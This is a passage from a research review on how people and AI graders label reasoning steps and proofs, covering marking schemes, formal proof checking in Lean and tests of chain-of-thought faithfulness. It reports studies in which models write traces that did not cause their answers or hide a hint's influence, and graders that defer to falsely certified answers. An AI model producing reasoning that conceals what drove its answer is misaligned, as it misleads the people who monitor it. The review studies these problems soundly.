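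IMProofBench's result of 56.2% suggests that a grading scale with few levels is not enough to make grading consistent, at least on research questions. "Minor" and "major" progress are as open to interpretation as "minor" and "significant" errors.

### What a marking scheme buys

A marking scheme for a particular problem settles in advance how much each part is worth. One of the ProofBench problems, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Its scheme divides the seven points as follows:

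| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Show by counting that two related polynomials must lack the same term | 2 |
| Deduce that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The scheme also caps a solution that stops after the counting argument at 3 points, and one with a flawed proof of the last part at 5. It deducts one point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that two of the roots are different, and gives no points for merely stating relevant theorems.

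Moore's professors had to decide for themselves how many points to deduct for a flawed lemma. Here the scheme sets the deduction, so two graders who spot the flaw should give similar scores. Ma and colleagues say they use schemes for this reason, and argue in a conference presentation that partial credit is otherwise highly subjective and inconsistent. Graders must still use some judgment, for example in deciding whether a weakness in the last part is a minor gap or a flaw.

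It is hard to say how much marking schemes improve consistency between graders. ProofBench's graders were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, compared with 72.3% for Gohr and colleagues' graders, even though ProofBench used a finer scale. But calibration and many low scores also made agreement easier for ProofBench's graders, and the two studies used different problems. A proper test would have the same people grade comparable proofs with and without a scheme.

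Ma and colleagues did run this comparison with language models as the graders. All six models came closer to the experts' scores with the marking scheme than with only general instructions. For OpenAI's o3, the share of scores within one point of the experts' rose from 49.5% to 72.8%. Some improvement was inevitable, because the experts had used the same schemes to set the scores that the models were compared with.

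Graders have less need for a problem-specific marking scheme when they only judge whether a proof is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges agreed about 90% of the time when given general rules on omissions and, where available, an official solution. A detailed scheme helps more when graders award points, because they must decide how much to deduct for every fault, not just whether the proof has a serious one.

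### What it costs

The first drawback of marking schemes is that they take work to write. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write them from the reference solutions. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset to be reasonable and of high quality, so about 22 of the 145 problems had a scheme that did not meet that standard. A bad scheme can be worse than none, because two graders who follow it will agree on the wrong score.

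The more serious risk is that a scheme penalises a valid proof because its author did not foresee the method. Gohr and colleagues constructed a test of this for their automated feedback system. The task is to show that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. Their solution is short:

1. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6.
2. There are infinitely many primes, so at least one of these two groups is infinite.
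3. If the first group is infinite, add 5 to each of its members. If the second is, add 7. All the sums are multiples of 6.

GPT-4.1 wrote a marking scheme and then used it to assess the correct proof. The scheme gave credit for writing a multiple of 6 as 3 plus another number and hoping that the other number is prime. This almost never works, because the other number is also a multiple of 3. The model's feedback described the proof as having significant logical gaps and recommended the scheme's method instead.

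Another model, o4-mini, wrote a scheme based on a much more advanced theorem, but it still recognised that the simple proof was complete. A scheme that omits a valid method therefore does harm only when the grader can't or won't give credit for methods outside the scheme. Both graders were language models, and an experienced mathematician probably would not have made GPT-4.1's mistake on such a short proof. With a ten-page argument in an unfamiliar style, a mathematician would be more tempted to look for the expected steps and mark the rest down.

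Ma and colleagues guarded against this by telling their experts to treat the scheme as a detailed reference rather than a rigid checklist, and to give credit for valid alternatives. This works well for a complete proof, which gets 7 whatever its method. An incomplete proof by an unexpected route is harder to grade because no part of the scheme corresponds to the model's work. The grader has to estimate how far along the route the model got, and may have to finish the proof to do so. Mahdavi and colleagues similarly say that partial credit becomes ambiguous when an automated grader cannot solve the problem by the method the solution attempts, even if it can solve it another way.

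Their remedy is to collect many correct solutions to each problem from an online forum, group them by method, and build the scheme from the group closest to the proof under review. Human graders could do the same, and alternative solutions to well-known competition problems are easy to find. Research questions may have only one known proof, or none. In IMProofBench, the question writers describe 23 of the 77 questions as open, so no one could have written a detailed scheme for those in advance.

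A sensible compromise for competition problems would be for graders to use the scheme on proofs that follow a known method and flag the rest. A second grader could then score the flagged proofs, where a scheme helps least, without seeing the first score. ProofBench's 41% rate of second grading would probably be more than enough to cover them.

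## Can automated graders or proof checkers replace human ones?

Careful human grading is too slow for most people who want step labels. Pandit and colleagues' annotators spent about 16 minutes on each step of the *Hard2Verify* solutions. In 2026, Wang and colleagues had a panel of language models grade the same 200 solutions for about six cents each. Whether the cheaper grades can replace human ones depends on how the machine produces them.

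### Labels from sampled continuations

The simplest automatic labels come from counting how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a step, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. If the $K$ continuations end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the "soft" label is the share that are right:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)$$

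The "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation is right, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model continues eight times from the false step in the ticket problem, "Three child tickets cost 3 × 5 = 18 dollars". Six continuations correct the 18 to 15 and reach the right change, 19 dollars. The other two keep the 18 and answer 16. Because six continuations recover from the error, the false step gets a soft label of 6/8 = 0.75 and a hard label of 1, which marks it as correct. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a sound first step can get a label of 0 because no continuation reaches the correct answer.

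Drawing more continuations doesn't solve this. Suppose a wrong step on an easy problem and a sound step on a hard one each lead to the right answer 10% of the time. With eight continuations, each step has a 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% chance of a hard label of 1. With 64, the chance is 99.9% for both. The method can't distinguish the two steps because it estimates how often each leads to the right answer, and that rate is the same for both.

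*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Seven models wrote the continuations, and the resulting labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, compared with 50% for coin flips. Labels from bigger models did not agree with the human ones more often. Those from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched on 63.1% of steps, while those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion matched on 65.5%. One likely reason is that a more capable model repairs more mistakes, and so gives credit to more wrong steps. When the researchers had another model look for such repairs and counted them as failures, agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

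A reward model trained on such labels learns their faults. The researchers trained one on about a million uncorrected labels and used it to pick the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems. It picked a right answer 71.5% of the time, less often than the solver's single default attempt (72.7%) or a majority vote among the eight (75.8%). After they removed the repaired continuations and let the reward model revise doubtful labels during training, it picked a right answer 75.9% of the time, about as often as the majority vote.

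### Language models as graders

A language model can also grade steps directly, either as a process reward model or as a general-purpose model that follows instructions and lists the errors it finds.

*PRMBench* is one of the few tests of step grading that include a human baseline. GPT-4o altered correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction or a missing condition. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the altered solutions and judged over 92% of the changes sound. People scored 83.8 out of 100 on the test. The best of 25 models scored 68.8, and the best process reward model scored 68.2. Math-Shepherd, a well-known reward model trained on labels from sampled continuations, scored 47.0.

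The gap was widest for some of the subtler faults. People scored 80.2 at spotting redundant steps, while the process reward model that did best overall scored 50.4. On a small set of solutions without faults, several models scored 100 and people scored 96.2, but a grader that never flagged anything would also score 100.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and general-purpose models have since become much better graders. The most recent broad comparison is by Wang and colleagues, from August 2026. They report a "balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that a grader catches and the share of right steps that it passes:

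| Grader | Balanced F1 on *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b that debate | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| Strongest process reward models (from an earlier test) | 35–60 |

A single copy of gpt-oss-120b, a cheap open model, scores only about 69. Most of the debating panel's gain over that score comes from pooling what the copies find, and can be had by simply marking every step that any copy objected to. Majority voting, the usual way to settle human labels, did roughly 9 to 26 points worse than debate because the models seldom objected to exactly the same step. Human graders also have trouble agreeing on where an error is.

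Automated graders that score high on olympiad mathematics do not always score high on other tasks. On DeltaBench, which also covers code and general reasoning, the panel scored 61.5, GPT-5.4 scored about the same, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4. Newer models are now available, and some may do better.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 48 experts as graders of whole proofs. The experts spent over 1,000 hours on more than 1,300 proofs, which five models had written for 272 university-level problems. They scored each proof from 0 to 1, with at least 0.9 counting as a pass.

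The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of the seven graders, passed a similar share, 74.1%, but these included 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. The published rates imply that it also failed about 9% of those they had passed. That gives about 82% agreement and a kappa of 0.56. Pairs of people have agreed on about 90% of verdicts, though on other proofs. The most lenient model, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

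Language models can grade too strictly as well as too leniently. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average, while Grok 4 scored complex analysis 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis let proofs skip routine steps that the models require. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found similar strictness in a computer science course. Teaching assistants and a grader built on o3-mini, an older and smaller model, marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The automated grader often found a real mistake but rated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also deducted marks for omissions that the course allowed and for methods that differed from the instructor's.

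Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme, which penalised advanced theorems used without proof. The correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, falling from 0.69 to 0.67, and they conclude that more detailed instructions have diminishing returns. This conclusion is slightly too strong. The experts had graded by the first scheme, so a model that followed the second should have agreed with them noticeably less. The result suggests that the model largely ignored the new rule. It doesn't show that a good scheme is useless, and in ProofBench, marking schemes brought all six models' scores closer to the experts'.

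### When the grader knows the answer

Many tests of automated graders give the grader the correct answer along with the solution. Yeadon and colleagues designed their main experiment to test whether having the answer makes models better at checking the reasoning or only tells them which solutions to distrust.

Eight language models looked for errors in the 237 physics traces. In one condition, they saw only the question and the trace. In a second, they also saw the reference answer, described as an unverified candidate. In a third, the researchers certified that answer as correct and warned that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed traces that a model flags and the share of clean traces that it passes, and is 0.5 for guessing.

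The models' mean balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer, and 0.796 with the certified answer. Without the answer, individual models ranged from 0.525, for one that flagged almost everything, to 0.844, for Claude Fable 5. The share of flawed traces in which the models found the exact first error rose less, from 26.1% to 37.9%.

About a third of the gain in balanced accuracy came from fewer false alarms on clean traces. The rest came from catching more of the flawed traces with wrong answers, which a grader can detect just by comparing two answers. With the certified answer, Qwen3-32B, a small model that had been close to guessing, flagged 96.2% of these traces, almost as many as Fable 5's 98.8%. Detection showed no sign of improvement on the 24 traces where flawed reasoning had led to a right answer. Checking the answer without reading the reasoning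 scores 0.888 on this set, higher than the average model with the certified answer.

The researchers then kept the traces the same but certified a wrong answer as correct. For flawed traces with a wrong answer, they certified that answer. For clean traces, they certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

| Traces | Answer certified as correct | Compared with | Change in share flagged |
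|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The true answer | No answer | +0.299 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | The true answer | No answer | −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030) |
| Wrong answer | The trace's own wrong answer | The true answer | −0.659 |
| Clean | Another model's wrong answer | The true answer | +0.580 |

A true certificate helped the models, but a false one lowered flagging to 0.389 below its level with no answer at all. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first error without seeing any answer. The models passed the trace in 98 of those cases when the researchers certified its wrong answer, but in only 2 when they certified the true answer. The false certificate also led the models to invent faults in clean traces, where 165 of 199 new objections blamed a reasoning step rather than the final answer.

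Being a strong grader was no protection. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces with no answer and 19.2% with the false certificate. (Seven models took part in these last two comparisons.)

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't irrational to trust an answer that someone says is reliable. But when a grader is given the answer, its score reflects two skills, and only one of them is reading the argument. Wrong answers also occur without anyone planting them. The researchers had to correct the official answers to 14 of the 79 questions before using them.

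People who grade steps usually see the reference answer too. The labellers of PRM800K and GRACE did, and ProcessBench's annotators had full reference solutions. If people react as the models did, they miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer, and published trace error rates are too low. When the reference answer is wrong, they would find faults in sound steps to explain the mismatch. Two raters with the same reference answer would also agree more often without grading more accurately.

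The experiment tested only language models, so all of this is conjecture when applied to people. A mathematician might use a reference solution mainly to understand the problem, and a full solution contains far more information than a bare answer. Someone could settle the question by randomly assigning human graders to see the true answer, a false one or none.

### What a proof checker leaves for people to judge

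A formal proof checker tests whether a proof is valid without relying on opinion. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a strict language, and a program checks every inference against fixed rules. Lean is the most widely used of these systems in mathematics. The argument that divided the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study went straight from n × n = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n. Lean would reject that argument until someone supplied the missing fact about primes.

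Checking a formal proof can require a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes Anthropic asking the author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's core has also had a bug, so its verdicts are not quite infallible.

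The larger risk is that the computer has checked the wrong theorem. The Xena post gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof.

A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the checker still accepts the proof. Suppose someone stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean required n to be at least 3 and, by mistake, also less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's problem.

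More innocent mismatches are common. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, many with Lean code. By the Xena post's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 results that have it does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily be misled.

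An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original in minutes, but some statements rest on long chains of definitions. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and argues that the working proof is the best evidence that the statement is right.

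The clearest case of people doing this work is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts before publication. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean version matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof matched the informal one.

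On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced, since a computer can check that a formal proof is valid. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which proof checkers do not check.

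A proof checker also can't determine whether an argument is informative. Readers want a proof to explain why the theorem is true and to offer methods they can use elsewhere, and valid proofs differ greatly in how well they do this. The written version of the Yang–Mills proof runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, and the committee planned to publish the Lean version first. It also intends to hold meetings to help physicists understand the work. OpenAI promised better citations and mathematical exposition in future releases when it announced its October papers in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

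Lean checks only the formal version of a proof. If whoever translates a written proof repairs a gap without saying so, the formal proof is valid but the written one still has the gap. The formal proof then confirms the conclusion, much as an answer key does, and readers who know that it passed may check the text less carefully. Most of the steps that people grade also have no formal version. Someone would first need to turn a doctor's inference from a blood test, or a claim about what a document supports, into mathematics.

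### Measuring machines against unreliable labels

Outside formal proof, researchers mostly judge automated graders by how well they match human labels, which contain mistakes. Those mistakes make a high score hard to interpret, although a low score is still fairly easy to interpret.

Suppose people label 100 steps and get 5 wrong. A perfect grader would match 95 of the labels. A second grader that makes the same 5 mistakes as the people, plus 5 more, would also match 95, although it is right about only 90 steps. A third grader that makes only the people's 5 mistakes would match all 100 labels and look better than the perfect one.

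Human and automated graders could realistically make the same mistakes, because reward models learn from human labels, and people and machines may rely on the same faulty answer key. Sometimes a model has also helped to write the labels. Yeadon and colleagues used several language models to help set their reference labels. They excluded the two that had labelled the traces from the group they tested, but that group included Fable 5, which they had accidentally consulted on about three disputed traces. Excluding Fable 5 does not change their main conclusion.

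Some results hold despite this objection. Suppose the expert verdicts on the university proofs were wrong 5% of the time in each direction, roughly what Dekoninck and colleagues estimated for single judges of competition proofs. A perfect grader would then appear to wrongly pass 11% of the proofs the experts failed, because those proofs would actually be sound. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%, far more than that, so most of its leniency must be real. If a future model's rate falls to 11%, these labels will not be enough to tell whether it is flawless.

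Scores on *Hard2Verify* may already be close to the limit imposed by errors in its labels. GPT-5 scored 85.8 in the original test, and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 when Wang and colleagues repeated it with the same instructions. Alternatively, the newer model may be no better at this task. Independent grades from a second team of experts would help distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark's reviewers worked from existing labels.

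*PRMBench* partly avoids this problem because its researchers know which errors GPT-4o was supposed to plant. But if up to 8% of the changes were unsound, some of the misses counted against humans in the 83.8 score were correct judgments. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones models make naturally.

"Human-level" is a loose standard because human graders differ so much. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), kappa between pairs of human graders on graduate graph theory proofs ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. A machine with a kappa of 0.65 would agree with people more than the least consistent pair agreed with each other, but less than the most consistent pair did. The fairest comparison has people and machines grade the same work. In the computer science course, Mahinpei and colleagues found that graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with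 each other on 86.7% of grades for the quality of a solution. The automated grader agreed with the two groups on 67.3% and 62.7%. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time and with the automated grader 33.3% of the time. With only 30 students, the margins of error are wide, but the automated grader clearly did not match a teaching assistant.

Automated graders can also be tested without human step labels. Wang and colleagues had a panel of models grade 1,920 attempts at AIME problems by nemotron-3-super. The panel found faults in 877 attempts, and nemotron-3-super tried those again. When told only which steps the panel had faulted, it got 71.2% right. When also given the panel's description of each error and its severity, it got 76.2% right. The explanations therefore contained useful information, whether or not human graders would have agreed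 with them. But a panel that had solved the problem could reveal part of the solution in its explanation, which would raise the score even if the panel had misdescribed the original mistake.

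## Does a trace that passes inspection show how the model reached its answer?

A grader can confirm that every step in a trace is correct without learning whether the model used any of them. Step grades measure soundness, meaning that the argument holds up. Causal faithfulness is about where the answer came from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) pictures it as a route: a model can work from the question through the trace to the answer, or go straight from the question to the answer and write a trace that had no effect on it. (The vocabulary doesn't help. *GRACE* calls a step "faithful" if the source supports it, which is grounding.)

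In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) give examples of mismatches in both directions. In one, a model correctly writes that 5 apples and 3 more make 8. The researchers change the step to 7 more apples and a total of 12, then let the model continue. It still answers 8. The original step was correct, but the model evidently didn't need it to get the answer.

In another task, the model has to keep track of coloured balls as people swap them. The researchers insert a false result for one swap, which gives Alice the blue ball. The model continues from there and wrongly answers that Alice has the blue ball. A grader should mark the inserted step wrong, even though it led the model to its answer.

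### Interfering with the trace

Researchers usually test causal faithfulness by interfering with a trace and watching what changes. Jia and Mu credit Lanham and colleagues with introducing two such tests, early answering and step removal, in 2023. The main kinds in use now are these:

| What researchers do | What they watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | Whether a later step or the answer changes | The question may contain the same information |
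| Alter a step and let the model continue | Whether it follows the change | The model may notice and recalculate |
| Stop the trace early and demand an answer | Whether the model already gives its final answer | An interrupted model may behave unusually |
| Erase a step's content from the model's weights | Whether the answer changes | Erasure is imprecise, and the model may have another route |
| Continue many times from before and after a step | How far the chance of the answer shifts | A necessary step shifts nothing if the model was sure to write it |

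Jia and Mu altered steps in traces from three small open models. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, cut everything after it and had the model carry on. (Asking for the answer in a new message would have let the model start again from the question.) These are their results for Gemma-2-9B, the model they tested most:

| Questions | Ignored the change | Corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
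|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning puzzles | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy falls from 86.5% on the first set to 57.9% on the last. Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps mostly don't affect the answer when a model finds the question easy, and that they affect it more when the question is hard.

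A simple program and a language model produced the labels behind this table, so two people independently labelled 500 of the continuations. They agreed on 97.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.93, and never disagreed about whether the model had followed the change to a wrong answer. Agreement on that category was easier to reach because their instructions defined it by a wrong final answer, so they had to check an answer rather than judge an argument.

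The human labels changed the results considerably. Of 119 continuations automatically labeled as corrections, the annotators judged that 86 ignored the change, since the model had carried on without engaging with the altered step. In a random sample that included 25 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, Gemma followed the change in 11 of the 25 (44%) according to the automatic labels, but in only 6 (24%) according to the human labels. Jia and Mu traced such errors in the automatic labels to the program that extracted the answers, which had usually mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's choice.

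The human figure for MMLU in the same sample was 4 out of 27 (15%), so the gap between the two sets could easily be due to chance. Arithmetic problems provide better evidence that difficulty plays a role. When Jia and Mu altered numbers, Gemma followed the change to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as more than doubling it. Those answers are whole numbers, so stray letters shouldn't matter, although the annotators did not check these cases.

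Even when the label "ignored" is correct, the model may still have used the original step. A student who had relied on their own working would also go back to the question if they found 5 + 7 in their working and 5 + 3 in the question. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test measures how tightly the written text constrains what comes next, not whether that text reflects the model's internal computation.

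In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from a model's internal activity partway through a trace. On MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, well before another language model could do so from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the text progressed. Stopping once the probe was confident shortened the traces by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. On easy questions, then, a grader may spend most of their time on steps that the model wrote after it had settled on an answer.

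Different tests can give different results for the same model. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) used extra training to erase the content of individual steps from a model, then asked the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. For Llama-3-8B on one set of multiple-choice questions, erasing a step changed the answer in 40% of cases, while planting a mistake in the written trace changed it in only 16%. The researchers treat the higher figure as a minimum, since a model may have several ways to reach the same answer.

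The measured rate of unfaithful reasoning also depends on how a study defines it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted flawed reasoning in the traces of 12 open models and classed 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful. An output counts as unfaithful if the model silently drops the planted flaw. It also counts if the model points out the flaw and returns to its original reasoning and answer, because the planted text then had no influence. The 49.7% is therefore not the share of traces that played no part in the answer.

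### What readers can tell from the text

All these tests require access to the model. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied whether people can see the connections between steps just by reading a trace.

The researchers took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 GSM8K problems and treated each sentence as a step. To find out what a sentence depended on, they deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the sentence again with randomness turned off. If the new version meant something clearly different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. Participants then saw the trace up to a chosen sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw how the chosen sentence would have begun if the influencing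 sentence had been deleted.

In one question, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the task is to pick the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct pick is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts to plan what to find first. The sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is an obvious pick, but deleting it changes nothing, presumably because the figure is still in the question.

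The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, picked the correct sentence 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. Readers can also agree on how a model reasoned and still be wrong. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants picked the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those questions. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.)

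The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, though, because Levy and colleagues measured what led a model to write a particular sentence, not what led it to the answer. In one question, the model writes that 16 divided by 4 is 4. Without the influential sentence, it starts to work out 25% of 16 with a decimal, which is the same calculation. In another, deleting "Okay, let's see" makes the model go straight to its conclusion instead of checking its result. A reader who follows the logic of a solution has no reason to suspect that such phrases affect what the model writes.

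The models could also solve all of these problems, and written steps seem to matter least on easy problems. People might do better on hard ones. Their accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen's, but with only about 25 questions for each model, the difference may come from the questions.

Judging whether a step supports the answer, which is closer to what step graders do, doesn't reveal much about the step's influence on the answer either. In the study that erased steps, participants rated how well a step supported the model's answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 100 cases, the correlation between these ratings and the effect of erasing the step was 0.15, or 0.27 after excluding steps whose erasure made the answer more likely. Imprecise erasure would weaken any correlation, so the real link may be stronger.

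Language models have trouble with this too. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue 50 times from just before and just after each step, and counted how often it reached its original answer. These counts show how much a step changes the chance of that answer, though they are a poor test of whether the step is correct. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar-looking self-checks. In the first, it questioned whether the problem setup contained an error, which had no effect. In the second, it questioned the coordinates of point A and found a wrong sign, which raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

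Only about 2% of the steps in the traces that Du and colleagues used for their main test had a clear effect. They trained several models to find these steps from the text alone. In solutions with correct answers, 8% to 29% of the steps these models ranked highest had an effect, compared with 55% to 72% in solutions with wrong answers. Obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the step that made a solution work. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity is a better guide to which steps are important than its text. The paper counts a step as important if the model loses the correct answer without it.

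Experts can nevertheless agree closely about "faithfulness" if they judge it by signs in the text. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 traces for *FaithCoT-Bench*. After the experts discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. They judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers to be faithful.

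These labels mix the two properties. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, which is a gap in the argument whether or not the model used that argument to reach its answer. The experts also couldn't see the models' internal workings. When Shen and colleagues compared the labels with a test that planted mistakes in the traces, the agreement was mostly modest, and for one model on one subject it was worse than guessing. They treat the labels as the truth and attribute the mismatch to the test, but the labels could just as well be at fault, because a trace that played no part in producing the answer may not look suspicious.

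### Traces written for readers

Graders never see the raw trace of many commercial models, because the deployed systems hide, summarise or otherwise moderate it (*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, 2026). *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI give developers a short summary, and that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes such summaries. A grader who finds a mistake in one can't tell which model made it. A tidy derivation also doesn't show the order in which things happened. In 9 of 18 mathematics traces from Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers checked, the hidden text stated the answer before deriving it.

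The same caution applies to solutions that models write on request, such as the numbered steps in the physics study or proofs for an expert to mark. These are easier to grade because they are written for readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 least interpretable, summaries and after-the-fact explanations of those traces more interpretable, and correct traces generated by an algorithm most interpretable. They also ranked the algorithm's traces highest for faithfulness, which suggests that readers take clarity as a sign of faithfulness.

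Outsiders also can't run the usual tests when a model's trace is hidden. Han and colleagues could not reliably edit the reasoning of closed models. When they put the flawed reasoning into an ordinary conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's words.

### Are step grades still worth having?

Nwadike and colleagues regard imperfect faithfulness as something to measure and improve, not as a reason to give up on grading traces. In the meantime, graders can check an argument on its merits. A referee for a mathematics journal does the same, checking whether a proof is correct and hardly ever learning how the author found it.

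Some tests may also make traces look less faithful than they are. One common test puts a hint in the question and counts a trace as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this reading. As Nwadike and colleagues summarise the argument, a trace can leave out a cause and still be part of how that cause led to the answer.

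Relying on step grades is hardest to justify when people use them to explain a model's behaviour. Du and colleagues gave 100 accounts of personal conflicts to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. In each account, most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. The model took the writer's side 37% of the time, but 95% of the time when the researchers added a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. The share of traces with at least one step that clearly affected the verdict fell from 58% to 15%. In most hinted cases, the hint had in effect decided the verdict before the model wrote its reasons.

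A grader could mark each of those reasons fairly and still miss the hint's effect. The same would be true if a model that screens job applicants gave sensible arguments about experience when something else in the application determined its decision. Grading the arguments would show whether they justify the decision, but to find out what caused it, someone would have to change the application and see whether the decision changes.
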